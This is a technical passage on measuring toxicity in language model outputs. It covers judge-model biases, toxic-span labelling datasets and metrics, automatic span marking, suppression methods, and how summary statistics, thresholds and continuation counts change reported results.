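In Koh and colleagues' tests, small changes to the format of the definition, such as its spacing or capital letters, changed accuracy by less than three points at temperature 0. Paraphrasing the definition in less common terms had a larger effect, lowering the share of toxic texts found by 7.6 points in the dataset with the broader definition and raising it by 2.4 points in the profanity dataset. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made the judge's labels more stable. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, judges were highly consistent over three runs, but generally less so when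 the definition contained exceptions.

Changing the labelling model can affect test results more than rewording the definition. If an evaluator had switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.4-mini between two tests on the 766 Reddit posts, the number flagged as toxic would have fallen from about 219 to 120, a 45 percent reduction with no change to the posts.

Models with almost the same name can differ even more. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) tested models on ToxiGen's statements about social groups. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 53.2 percent of the non-toxic statements, compared with 1.1 percent for the version trained to follow instructions. A paper that names its judge only as "Llama 3.1" therefore omits information that could greatly change its result.

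### Systematic errors and missing answers

A judge can also have a consistent bias that rerunning it will not reveal. Yue had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments using the same definitions as the human raters. Haiku flagged 22 percent of the comments as toxic, while the raters flagged 7.6 percent. The raters therefore considered at least 65 percent of the comments Haiku flagged to be non-toxic.

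One cause was the word "you". Among comments that the raters called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without a second-person word and 51 percent of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6 and 10 percent. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven judges in the study flagged comments containing "you" too often.

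A suppression method that makes a model talk about people instead of to them could therefore lower the toxicity count without reducing the hostility. The bias did not appear when Haiku labelled chatbot dialogues, so evaluators need to check for it on the kind of text they are testing.

A language model used as a judge sometimes gives no label, and the texts it leaves unlabelled may not be typical. Yue excluded 198 comment threads in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had failed to choose an option for at least one comment. Human raters had called 9 percent of the comments in those threads toxic, compared with 7.5 percent in the remaining threads.

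An evaluator can show how much the missing answers matter by calculating the toxicity rate twice, counting the unanswered texts first as non-toxic and then as toxic. If a judge flags 60 of 1,000 outputs and gives no answer for 30, the toxicity rate by its standard is between 6 and 9 percent. If it flags 50 of 1,000 after suppression and gives no answer for 20, the rate is between 5 and 7 percent. These ranges overlap, so the apparent improvement could come entirely from the unanswered texts.

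### Errors shared with the tested model

A judge from the same family as the tested model may miss the same kinds of toxic text. The risk is clearest in methods like the one from *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, in which a model flags and rewrites its own toxic sentences, then learns from the pairs of original and rewritten sentences. Using that model to score the results would be circular, as would testing with a classifier that helped to develop it.

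The team avoided this by scoring the results with Perspective. After the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B was trained on its own corrections, the share of its outputs scoring above 0.5 fell from 39.5 to 20.0 percent. Perspective still rated a fifth of the outputs as toxic, even though the model had caught every toxic statement in the ToxiGen test. High accuracy on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge its own writing.

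Judges can learn the same errors from shared training data, just as Perspective and Detoxify can, so adding more judges helps less than it might seem. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) warn in *CARE* that a majority vote can then reinforce those errors. Their alternative estimates the influences that several judges share and separates them from the quality being measured. It cut errors by up to 26.8 percent compared with existing ways of combining judges.

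The basic version of the method assumes that the strongest pattern the judges share reflects true quality. That assumption could fail for toxicity if the word "you" strongly affects every judge's scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt.

### Checks on a judge model

The first precaution is to use a fixed model version. Zhang and colleagues list dated versions, such as GPT-5.4-mini-2026-03-17, where the provider offers them. A company can still withdraw a dated version, so downloadable weights are safer. Mamaev and colleagues used them for two of their three judges.

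The evaluator should also publish the whole prompt, including the boundary rules and examples, the model settings, and the code that parses the answers. Hartmann and colleagues call for this disclosure and warn that researchers track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of Perspective's models.

Repeated runs show how much of a result is random. When Yue had Haiku relabel about 60,000 comments, 2.4 percent of the toxic or non-toxic labels changed. Running a paraphrased definition is also useful because it shows how much the result depends on wording. If suppression lowers the toxicity rate from 6 to 5 percent but a paraphrase moves either figure by two percentage points, the evaluator has little evidence that the method works.

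Running the judge repeatedly cannot reveal a stable bias, so people need to label a sample under the same written definition, without seeing the judge's answers or knowing which outputs come from the suppressed model. The sample must contain enough toxic texts. In the Reddit study, the recall of 0.79 is based on only 112 toxic posts out of 766, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.86. The study also used these posts to pick the best of eight judges, which tends to inflate the chosen judge's score, so a fresh sample would give a fairer estimate. As with wordlists and classifiers, the sample should include outputs produced with and without suppression.

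## Labelling the toxic words within a text

Most of the words in a toxic text are usually harmless. Schouten and colleagues report that toxic words make up 13.2 percent of the average comment in the data released for a 2021 task at SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions. A label for the whole text therefore does not identify which words a suppression method should act on. If a model writes "Thanks for the map, you stupid liar", a method that makes every token less likely will also make the model less likely to thank people. If someone has marked "stupid liar" as the toxic span, the method can act on those tokens alone.

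The spans marked as toxic in a text also serve as a definition of toxicity, because they determine which words the method will suppress. Two people can agree that a text is toxic but disagree about which words make it toxic.

### The SemEval-2021 task

The organizers of SemEval-2021 Task 5 took toxic posts from Civil Comments and asked raters to highlight each toxic sequence of words. The competing teams then built programs to mark the same words. *MIPT-NSU-UTMN at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Kotyushev, Glazkova and Morozov, 2021) reports that there were 7,939 posts for training, 690 for trials and 2,000 for testing. An answer is a list of character positions, counted from zero. If the raters marked "stupid liar" in "You are a stupid liar", the correct answer is positions 10 to 20.

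The organizers scored each answer with a character-level F1:

precision = characters marked by both program and raters / characters marked by the program

recall = characters marked by both program and raters / characters marked by the raters

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The marked span "stupid liar" has 11 characters, including the space. A program that marks only "stupid" gets a precision of 1, a recall of 6/11 and an F1 of about 0.71. Other answers to the same text would score as follows.

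| Program marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stupid liar" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "stupid" | 1 | 6/11 | 0.71 |
| "liar" | 1 | 4/11 | 0.53 |
| "You are a stupid liar" | 11/21 | 1 | 0.69 |

Marking only "stupid" and marking the whole sentence earn nearly the same F1, but they would affect a suppression method very differently. If only "stupid" is marked, the model can still call people liars. Marking the whole sentence also makes the model less likely to produce "you are a", which begins many harmless sentences. Anyone choosing a span-marking program for suppression should therefore look at precision and recall separately.

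The final score is the average F1 over all posts. Salemi, Sabri and colleagues (2021) tested several methods in *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*. Random labels scored 0.17, a list of 1,616 hateful words scored 0.332, and the language model BERT scored 0.67 after training on the marked posts. Their best entry, which kept only the characters that three trained models all marked, scored 0.684. The winning team scored 0.7083, and the average over all teams was 0.578. Kotyushev and colleagues came 27th out of 91, and the teams just above and below them were within 0.0002 of their score. A gap that small cannot show which program is better, especially when the raters' own labels are uncertain.

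### How far raters agree

In the SemEval data, the lowest agreement between raters was a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Atil and colleagues found similar agreement in TRuST, a dataset that relabels texts from SemEval and four other collections, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 for toxic spans and 0.56 for whether a text was toxic. Both alphas are below the common minimum of 0.667.

The two results for spans are not closely comparable, because Atil and colleagues calculated alpha with a distance that gives partial credit when two raters' spans overlap. For example, "stupid" and "stupid liar" count as a smaller disagreement than "stupid" and "liar". Only three of their six trained raters were still available for this part, and a different three might have shown higher or lower agreement.

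Raters can also sincerely disagree about how to apply the instructions. Atil and colleagues told raters to choose the words that cause the toxicity. Their example is a sentence about the need to ignore the needs of disabled people, and the right answer is only "ignore". Another careful reader might have marked "ignore the needs", or the whole sentence.

Some labels are wrong. Salemi and colleagues show a post that begins "except for one thing they are liars", in which the marked text is "r one th", probably because the label's position shifted. In another post, the label covers "harm" in an ordinary question but misses a vulgar insult with a disguised spelling. The team says such cases are not extremely common.

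Schouten and colleagues read samples of their own programs' mistakes and found the human label doubtful in 23.5 percent of the SemEval cases and 40.9 percent of those from HateXplain, a set of Twitter and Gab posts with marked words. A program therefore loses points for some answers that a reader would accept. These percentages are not error rates for the whole datasets, because wrong labels are more likely to turn up among a program's apparent mistakes.

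### Toxic texts with no marked span

In 19.7 percent of the toxic posts in the SemEval test set, no words are marked. One possible reason is implicit toxicity, where the sentence as a whole implies something hostile. "Women should leave engineering to people who can do it" is demeaning, but no word in it is toxic. Kotyushev and colleagues give a similar example of a sarcastic post that indirectly calls people of a certain origin inferior.

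The other possible reason is that the raters disagreed, since the organizers kept only the characters that a majority had marked. Suppose three raters read "What a clown, go back to your cave". One marks "clown", another marks "go back to your cave", and the third marks nothing. No character has two votes, so the post ends up without a span, although two of the three raters marked one.

The 19.7 percent is a poor estimate of how much toxicity is implicit, because disagreement or error probably accounts for a good part of it. Kotyushev and colleagues found posts without a span that were openly abusive, including one that called a politician "a serial killer and thief" and one that used a common vulgar insult. The share of posts without a span was only 6.1 percent in the training set. Both sets came from the same collection of news comments, and there is no obvious reason for implicit toxicity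 to be three times as common in one of them.

Posts in which the raters marked nothing also have a large effect on the score, because a program gets 1 on them for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything. A program that never marked a word would score 0.197 on the test set, which is higher than the random labels scored. A program that marked something in every post could score at most 0.803.

In HateXplain, by contrast, only about 3 percent of toxic posts lack a span. Atil and colleagues let raters mark the entire sentence, and raters did so in 33 percent of the toxic texts. When they marked particular words instead, the median span was one word long.

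Empty labels and whole-sentence labels are both of little use to a method that works token by token. If the label for the sentence about women and engineering is empty, the method has no effect on that sentence, and the model can go on writing others like it. If the whole sentence is marked, the method suppresses the words "women" and "engineering". A method built on marked tokens is therefore likely to work better on open insults than on demeaning claims, and a test that mostly counts open insults will not show the difference.

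### Moving from one dataset to another

A developer who trains a program to mark spans will usually want to run it on other kinds of text, such as a model's outputs. To test how well programs work after such a change, Schouten and colleagues trained each one on either SemEval's news comments or HateXplain's social media posts, then tested it on both. The table gives F1, multiplied by 100, on texts already known to be toxic.

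| Method | Tested on HateXplain, trained on HateXplain | Tested on HateXplain, trained on SemEval | Tested on SemEval, trained on SemEval | Tested on SemEval, trained on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on marked spans | 74.9 | 42.7 | 64.4 | 25.7 |
| Wordlist learned from marked spans | 64.7 | 24.6 | 59.8 | 13.6 |
| Words that most affect a toxicity classifier (best variant) | 54.0 | 39.0 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
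| Wiegand list, base | 47.4 | 47.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Wiegand list, expanded | 44.9 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 46.1 |

BERT was clearly the best method when the training and test posts came from the same dataset. When tested on the other dataset, it lost between two-fifths and three-fifths of its score, and both versions of the ready-made Wiegand list beat it. The ready-made lists have the same score in both columns because they involve no training.

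The two datasets differ in their instructions to raters as well as their sources. SemEval's raters marked toxic words, while HateXplain's marked whatever justified their label for the post. Atil and colleagues note that this can include the name of the group under attack. A program trained on HateXplain might therefore mark "immigrants" in a SemEval comment and lose points for it. Schouten and colleagues looked for this error and found it in only 2.2 percent of the BERT mistakes they sampled on SemEval, so it explains little of the drop.

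BERT's bigger problem was missing plain insults that were rare or absent in its training posts. After training on HateXplain, it missed an explicitly toxic word in 32.3 percent of the sampled mistakes on SemEval, compared with 1.7 percent for the expanded Wiegand list. A good list can catch much of the toxic language because people reuse the same insults. The 7,065 spans in TRuST contain only 1,334 different expressions.

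The lists might have done even better with whole-word matching. The program also matched entries inside longer words, so it marked "ho" in "somehow" and "lame" in "blame". Such errors appeared in 31.1 percent of the expanded list's sampled mistakes on SemEval.

The advantage of ready-made lists is less general than the table suggests. Both versions of another list, HurtLex, scored lower on HateXplain (36.4 and 40.3) than the transferred BERT. The Wiegand list's lead also shrank when the methods also had to identify which texts were toxic. On the toxic posts in SemEval, the expanded list then scored 23.4 and BERT 20.3. All the methods used the same classifier for this step, and when trained on HateXplain, it missed many toxic news comments. The study covered only two datasets and one language model, from 2018.

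Later language models can mark toxic spans without training on labelled examples. Atil and colleagues prompted several models to put double brackets around the toxic words, or to answer "all sentence" if no particular words were responsible. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.65 on TRuST, close to the 0.70 of SpanBERT, a relative of BERT that the team trained on the dataset. GPT-4o tended to mark too much, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.79. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 marked too little, with a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.22. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

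### Marking spans automatically

People cannot mark every toxic token in a large body of text, so developers of suppression methods leave most of the marking to programs. These programs work differently and can mark different words in the same sentence, such as "that stupid idiot should go back to his cave".

One approach is to remove each token in turn and see whether a classifier's toxicity score falls. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, label a token as toxic if

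score of the whole text − score without the token ≥ a fixed threshold

Suppose the classifier gives the example sentence a toxicity score of 0.97. Removing "stupid" lowers the score to 0.95, removing "idiot" lowers it to 0.90, and removing any other single word leaves it at 0.97. With a threshold of 0.2 for the drop in score, the program marks nothing, because each insult keeps the score high when the other is removed. If "idiot" were the only insult, removing it might lower the score from 0.95 to 0.30, and the program would mark it. The approach can fail on the most abusive texts, where several words would each be enough to make the text toxic. Removing words in groups would help, but it would require many more runs of the classifier.

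Using gradients avoids the repeated runs. A gradient measures how much the classifier's score would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. Schouten and colleagues rescaled these values so that they added up to 1 for each text, then marked every word above a threshold. In the example, "idiot" might get 0.45, "stupid" 0.30, and the other seven words 0.25 between them. A threshold of 0.2 would mark both insults, while 0.4 would mark only "idiot".

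The team used spans that people had marked to choose the thresholds, so even this approach needs some human labels to work well. On a new dataset, it kept 62 percent of its performance on average, compared with 50 percent for the trained language models. However, it missed explicitly toxic words more often than any other approach in the study.

Salemi and colleagues labelled toxic words using a classifier's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the classifier's internal summary of a text. The method scored 0.609 in the competition. It found 78 percent of single-word spans but only 16 percent of longer spans in full, because the weights tended to concentrate on one word. In the example, it might well mark "idiot" and leave out "stupid".

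Influence functions start from the language model's behaviour. They estimate how the trained model would change if one piece of its training text counted for slightly more. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) use them to find the training tokens that make toxic continuations more likely:

1. They take prompts and continuations from RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify scores the continuations, and the team treats those above 0.75 as toxic and those below 0.25 as non-toxic.
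2. For each training token, they estimate its influence on the toxic continuations and subtract its influence on the non-toxic ones. Without the subtraction, punctuation and words like "the" score highly because they affect nearly all text.
3. They keep the 1 percent of tokens with the highest scores, and rank documents by how many of these tokens they contain and how high the scores are.
4. Starting with the top document, they mark each of these tokens and the token on either side of it. They stop when they have marked 2 percent of the training text.

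If the example sentence appeared in the training text and both insults had high scores, the program would mark "that stupid idiot should". People would probably not call "that" or "should" toxic, but a token belongs in the set if acting on it makes the model less toxic. Disagreement with human labels, and therefore a low span F1, would not count against the approach.

Influence functions take far more computation than the other approaches. Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model would take 145 hours on a single high-end chip. Coalson and colleagues reduced this to 7.5 hours by using a much smaller model and numerical shortcuts.

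A judge model can also mark the words. In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) first use a toxicity classifier to select toxic responses. They then give GPT-5.6-sol the prompt, the response and the classifier's label, and ask it to copy out one unbroken span. It may not change the label, and if no single expression is toxic, it has to choose a meaningful fragment. For the example sentence, it would probably return "stupid idiot". Because it can return only one span, it would have to copy nearly the whole sentence to include "go back to his cave" as well.

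The table sums up the example. The scores behind it are invented, but the rules are the ones described above.

| Way of marking | Words marked | What decides that they are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Wordlist | "stupid", "idiot" | Whoever wrote the list |
| Removing one word at a time | None | A classifier |
| Gradients, threshold 0.2 | "stupid", "idiot" | A classifier |
| Gradients, threshold 0.4 | "idiot" | A classifier |
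| Influence functions | "that", "stupid", "idiot", "should" | The continuations that a classifier called toxic |
| Judge model, rules of Wu and colleagues | "stupid idiot" | A classifier for the text, the judge for the words |

Four of these five ways of marking depend on a classifier, so they adopt its definition of toxicity and its mistakes. For example, if a classifier wrongly flags "My sister is a lesbian and teaches maths" and removing "lesbian" lowers the score, the program marks that word as toxic. Under Wu and colleagues' rules, the judge must also mark something, and it is expressly allowed to choose a description of someone's identity. A suppression method using these labels would make the model less likely to mention lesbians at all.

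A judge model with a written definition of toxicity could prevent some of these errors if it were allowed to reject the classifier's label. The instructions for *CANS* do not define toxicity, because the classifier has already labelled each response as toxic or non-toxic.

### How suppression methods use the marked tokens

Singh and colleagues use marked tokens to steer activations. For each one, they take the model's last internal activation before it computes the logits, and calculate the direction in which a small change would most increase the token's probability. They then find the few directions that the toxic tokens have most in common. While the model writes, the method removes part of its activation along those directions:

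new activation = old activation − strength × (part of the activation along the toxic directions)

At the strength of 0.5 that the team chose for the model Mistral-7B, the method halves any component along a toxic direction and leaves everything at right angles to the toxic directions unchanged. The average Detoxify score of Mistral-7B's outputs fell from 50.39 to 31.39 percent, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.71 to 9.19. On the smaller GPT-2 Medium, the score barely fell, from 54.25 to 53.93 percent. The team used one classifier to mark the tokens and another to score the outputs, which makes the test less circular.

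Wu and colleagues change the strength of individual neurons, the small units whose activations the network combines at each layer. For each neuron, they estimate how much a change would lower the probability of the marked words and how much it would alter the model's output on ordinary text. The size of the adjustment depends on the ratio of the first effect to the second. If changing either of two neurons would lower the probability equally, but changing one would alter the output on ordinary text four times as much, that neuron gets a quarter of the adjustment. The method keeps every neuron between 0.25 and 1.75 times its normal strength and builds the changes into the weights, so the model runs as fast as before.

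On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, this method cut the toxic-prompt rate of Qwen3-4B from 19.17 to 1.00 percent, and the model's average score on three capability tests rose slightly, from 74.48 to 74.96. For Llama-2-7B, the rate fell from 37.33 to 16.50 percent. The reduced rates are the lowest across the strengths the team tried, so a developer choosing a strength in advance might do worse. A simpler version, which ignored side effects and scaled a selected group of neurons by the same amount, reached 4.33 percent on Qwen3-4B and lowered the capability score to 72.77. The results therefore depend heavily on how a method uses its spans, as well as on how good the spans are.

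Coalson and colleagues act earlier, while the model is learning. Normal training raises the probability of each token in the training text, given the words before it. Their version does this for unmarked tokens and lowers the probability of marked ones. The quantity that training tries to make as small as possible is

loss = −(sum of log probabilities of unmarked tokens) + λ × (sum of log probabilities of marked tokens)

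The number λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 0, the model learns nothing from predicting the marked tokens. The team used 1. At higher values, training broke down and the models repeated tokens endlessly.

The team trained the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B with and without the penalty and drew 25 continuations of each test prompt. According to Detoxify, the penalty reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 59.1 to 6.5 percent, a cut of 89 percent. Perplexity rose from 18.74 to 22.22. But the examples that taught the method what to suppress were also chosen using Detoxify. When the team rescored the same outputs with a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity, the penalty reduced the share from 56.3 to 23.0 percent, a cut of 59 percent.

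The smaller reduction in toxicity fits the expectation that marked tokens help less with implicit toxicity. It could also come from the circularity of testing with Detoxify, and this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the method greatly reduced toxicity under a measure that was not used to build it.

Small changes to the marking rule also had a large effect. In tests on the smaller Pythia-410M, marking one neighbour on each side of a high-scoring token left 9 percent of prompts with a toxic continuation. Marking no neighbours left 43 percent, and marking two left 45 percent. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the wider window includes too much harmless context. The limit on the total number of marked tokens may add to the problem, because every extra neighbour counts towards it.

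### Are span labels better than whole-text labels?

Testing whether span labels are worth the extra work requires changing only the labels. A researcher could run a method with only the toxic spans marked, then run it again with each text that contains such a span marked in full. None of the three suppression studies above reports this comparison for toxicity. DETER, a pretraining study from November 2026, compares span labels with whole-text labels for medical knowledge, which is weak evidence about toxicity.

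Coalson and colleagues trained versions of Pythia-410M on the same sample of web text, treating its toxic parts differently for each version. They then used Detoxify to score the models' continuations.

| Treatment of the training text | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| No change | 57.5% |
| Replace whole texts that Detoxify scores above 0.25 | 33.4% |
| Learn nothing from predicting the marked tokens (λ = 0) | 26% |
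| Penalize the marked tokens (λ = 1) | 9% |

Ignoring marked tokens worked better than replacing whole texts. However, the team chose the tokens with influence functions and the texts with Detoxify, so the selection method could explain the better result. Penalizing the tokens instead of ignoring them brought a larger improvement. The team did not try penalizing whole texts, which would probably damage the model because most words in those texts are harmless.

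An earlier experiment by the same team used influence functions to choose whole texts. Removing up to 10 percent of the training text reduced the toxicity of Pythia-160M by at most 10 percent. Removing half of it reduced toxicity by 33 percent but worsened perplexity by 21 percent. This suggests that whole texts are too coarse a unit for influence scores, although the comparison is confounded because the earlier experiment also did not subtract the influence on non-toxic continuations.

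Results for activation steering are mixed. Singh and colleagues compared their method, which uses marked tokens, with DETOX, which finds toxic directions by contrasting toxic data with non-toxic data and does not rely on removing tokens one by one. On Mistral-7B, toxicity was 31.39 percent with marked tokens and 34.78 percent with DETOX. On GPT-2 Medium, toxicity was much lower with DETOX, at 24.49 percent against 53.93 percent with marked tokens. The methods also differ in which layers they change and how they find the directions, so neither result can be attributed to the labels.

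## Turning labels into a score

A test with 1,000 prompts and 25 continuations of each produces 25,000 labels or scores, which the evaluator has to condense into one or two figures. Researchers do this in at least four ways, and the choice can change how much a suppression method appears to have helped.

### Four summaries of the same outputs

With N prompts, k continuations of each prompt and a threshold t, the four summaries are:

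- average toxicity = sum of all scores / (N × k)
- toxic share = number of scores that reach t / (N × k)
- expected maximum toxicity = sum of each prompt's highest score / N
- toxicity probability = number of prompts whose highest score reaches t / N

Average toxicity and toxic share count every continuation equally, while expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability use only the most toxic continuation of each prompt. Gehman and colleagues introduced the last two for RealToxicityPrompts. The HELM benchmark uses toxic share as its main toxicity score. If a measure gives only yes-or-no labels, counted as 1 and 0, average toxicity equals toxic share, and expected maximum toxicity equals toxicity probability.

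Here are invented scores for three continuations of each of four prompts.

| Prompt | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.65 |
| B | 0.60, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.55, 0.05, 0.10 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 |
| D | 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 |

Without suppression, the 12 scores add up to 4.60, so average toxicity is 0.38. The highest scores for the four prompts are 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.80, which gives an expected maximum toxicity of 0.65.

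| Summary | Without suppression | With suppression | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity | 0.38 | 0.29 | −24% |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.65 | 0.50 | −23% |
| Toxic share, threshold 0.5 | 42% | 33% | −20% |
| Toxic share, threshold 0.7 | 25% | 0% | −100% |
| Toxicity probability, threshold 0.5 | 75% | 75% | None |
| Toxicity probability, threshold 0.7 | 50% | 0% | −100% |

Depending on the summary and the threshold, the method does nothing, removes about a quarter of the toxicity, or removes all of it.

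Published results differ in the same way. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang and colleagues roughly halved the toxic share of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, but the worst outputs were still very toxic. The mean of the 50 highest scores fell only from 90.0 to 78.5 percent, and the single highest score from 96.8 to 90.6 percent. On a smaller model, an older method called CMD had a lower maximum score than theirs (90.2 against 91.1 percent) but a higher toxic share (14.4 against 11.4 percent). The toxic share is better evidence, because a maximum over the whole test depends on one output.

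*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar et al., 2024) tested 62 models with prompts in 17 languages. It mostly reports average toxicity because the other summaries showed similar trends. But in one group of six multilingual models, tested in the languages with the most training text, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest average toxicity (0.197) and the lowest toxicity probability (0.264). This could be because its toxic outputs were concentrated on a few prompts, or because many of its scores were moderately high but below 0.5.

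Readers also need the formula because researchers use the name "toxicity probability" for different summaries. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the average score, expressed as a percentage. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) describes it as the fraction of outputs that score above 0.5. For the invented scores without suppression, the first definition gives 38 percent, the second gives 42 percent, and Gehman and colleagues' formula gives 75 percent.

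### Where to set the threshold

In the example, suppression lowered the worst scores from 0.75–0.90 to 0.55–0.65. With a threshold of 0.7, all the toxic outputs seem to disappear, because their scores now fall below it. Most of the improvement doesn't show up in the results if the threshold is 0.5, since those outputs still count as toxic.

Tests usually use a threshold of 0.5, but websites that moderate comments tend to use a higher one. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most users of Perspective, including the New York Times, choose a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 (*How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*). A reduction measured at 0.5 may therefore be a poor guide to how many outputs such a site would block. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often choose a threshold ad hoc and don't report it in their papers.

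Evaluators should choose the main threshold before they see the results, then report the toxic share at several other thresholds as well. They should also say whether a score exactly on the threshold counts as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that Gehman and colleagues' paper counts scores of 0.5 or more as toxic, while their code counts only scores above 0.5. The difference hardly matters for a classifier that returns many decimal places, but a judge model that rates text from 0 to 100 may often give a score of exactly 50.

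### The number of continuations

Toxicity probability rises with the number of continuations because every extra draw is another chance of a toxic one. If each continuation is toxic with probability p, independently of the others, then

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Continuations per prompt | p = 2% | p = 1% | p = 20% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 3% | 49% | 27% |
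| 10 | 18% | 10% | 89% | 65% |
| 25 | 40% | 22% | 99.6% | 93% |

Saglam and Kalogerias drew three continuations, HELM draws five and Jain and colleagues drew ten, so their toxicity probabilities are not comparable. The same model can have a toxicity probability of 18 percent in one paper and 40 percent in another.

The number of continuations also changes how large an improvement appears. A method that halves the risk that a continuation is toxic, from 20 to 10 percent, lowers toxicity probability by 27 percent at k = 10 but by only 7 percent at k = 25, where almost every prompt still produces at least one toxic continuation. Toxic share would fall by half in both cases, so it is the more sensitive summary for models that are often toxic.

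Some prompts are more likely than others to produce toxic text. Suppose that 2 percent of continuations are toxic, but all of them come from a tenth of the prompts, each with a 20 percent risk per continuation. At k = 25, the toxicity probability is then about 10 percent, compared with 40 percent if every prompt had the same 2 percent risk. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, 4.2 percent of GPT-2's individual outputs scored above 0.5. If every prompt carried that risk, the toxicity probability at k = 25 would be 66 percent, but Gehman and colleagues measured 48 percent on non-toxic prompts. Unequal risk could explain the gap, although the studies may also have used different prompts and scoring.

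Expected maximum toxicity also rises with k. When Gehman and colleagues generated text from GPT-2 without a prompt, the value was 0.44 for 25 continuations and 0.65 for 100.

A suppression method can lower these scores just by returning fewer outputs. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (2025) describes a system for suggesting search queries where this happened. The system could reject toxic suggestions and return fewer than the usual four, which left fewer chances for a toxic one to appear. The researchers therefore added versions of both summaries that penalize missing suggestions.

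### How often did PPLM get a chance?

In the original RealToxicityPrompts study, PPLM may have ranked ahead of DAPT (further training on non-toxic text) because it was scored on fewer continuations. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM had a toxicity probability of 0.17 and DAPT had 0.23. The caption of the results table gives 25 continuations for every method, but it is probably wrong, because the text and the list of PPLM's settings both give 10 for PPLM, which took 14 seconds per continuation.

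If PPLM had 10 continuations per prompt, its toxicity probability at 25 can be bounded as follows:

1. For each prompt, let q be the probability that all 10 continuations are non-toxic. The average of q over the prompts is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83.
2. If one continuation is non-toxic with probability c, then q = c^10. The probability that 25 continuations are all non-toxic is c^25, which equals q^2.5.
3. Because q lies between 0 and 1, q^2.5 is never larger than q. Its average is at most 0.83, so toxicity probability at k = 25 is at least 0.17. It equals 0.17 only if some prompts always produce a toxic continuation and the rest never do.
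4. The curve q^2.5 bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least 0.83^2.5, or 0.63. Toxicity probability is therefore at most 0.37, which it reaches if all prompts carry the same risk.

PPLM's figure at 25 continuations would thus lie between 0.17 and about 0.37, a range that includes DAPT's 0.23. If only half the prompts carried any risk, and carried it equally, the figure would be 0.32. If only a quarter did, it would be 0.24, slightly worse than DAPT's. PPLM would keep its lead only if toxic outputs were concentrated on few prompts, and the published averages do not show whether they were. On the toxic prompts, PPLM's 0.49 likewise becomes a range from 0.49 to 0.81, which includes DAPT's 0.59.

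PPLM's run also used GPT-2 Medium instead of the smallest GPT-2, which probably mattered little because the two models had nearly equal toxicity without suppression. It sampled each token from the ten most likely, while the other methods used nucleus sampling. This could have lowered toxicity by excluding unusual words, apart from any effect of PPLM itself.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reprinted the 0.17 in a table whose caption again gives the number of continuations as 25. A reader who saw only that table would have no reason to doubt the comparison.

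### Which text receives the score

Gehman and colleagues scored each continuation without its prompt. Scoring the two together can hide an improvement. Suppose that 22 percent of the prompts are toxic and that the classifier flags any text containing a toxic prompt. A method that cuts toxic continuations from 10 to 2 percent, an 80 percent reduction, would then lower the toxic share of the combined texts only from about 30 to 24 percent, a 21 percent reduction.

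Welbl and colleagues' human raters saw both the prompt and the continuation but judged only whether the continuation added to the toxicity. After the prompt "Poor people don't deserve to live", the continuation "in nice houses" counted as toxic, while "in squalor" did not. This rule scores only what the model wrote and still takes the prompt into account, but most classifiers cannot apply it.

Output length and the way an output ends can matter just as much. A limit of 20 tokens may stop the model in the middle of a word, so that the start of "assume" remains as "ass" and triggers the classifier. Welbl and colleagues therefore repeated their automatic test with up to 100 tokens and removed unfinished sentences. These are the toxicity probabilities on non-toxic prompts:

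| Method | 20 tokens | Up to 100 tokens, unfinished sentences removed |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Training data without documents scoring above 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

PPLM was slightly better than filtering the training data in the first test and clearly worse in the second. The measured benefit of filtering grew from 36 to 65 percent, while PPLM's barely changed. On toxic prompts, filtering was better in both tests. The team changed the length and the endings at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from these results which change reversed the order.

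Longer outputs give a classifier more context, but they also give the model more chances to write something toxic, and they may exceed Perspective's 501-character limit. Jain and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs averaged 524 characters, so Perspective probably didn't score the ends of many of them.

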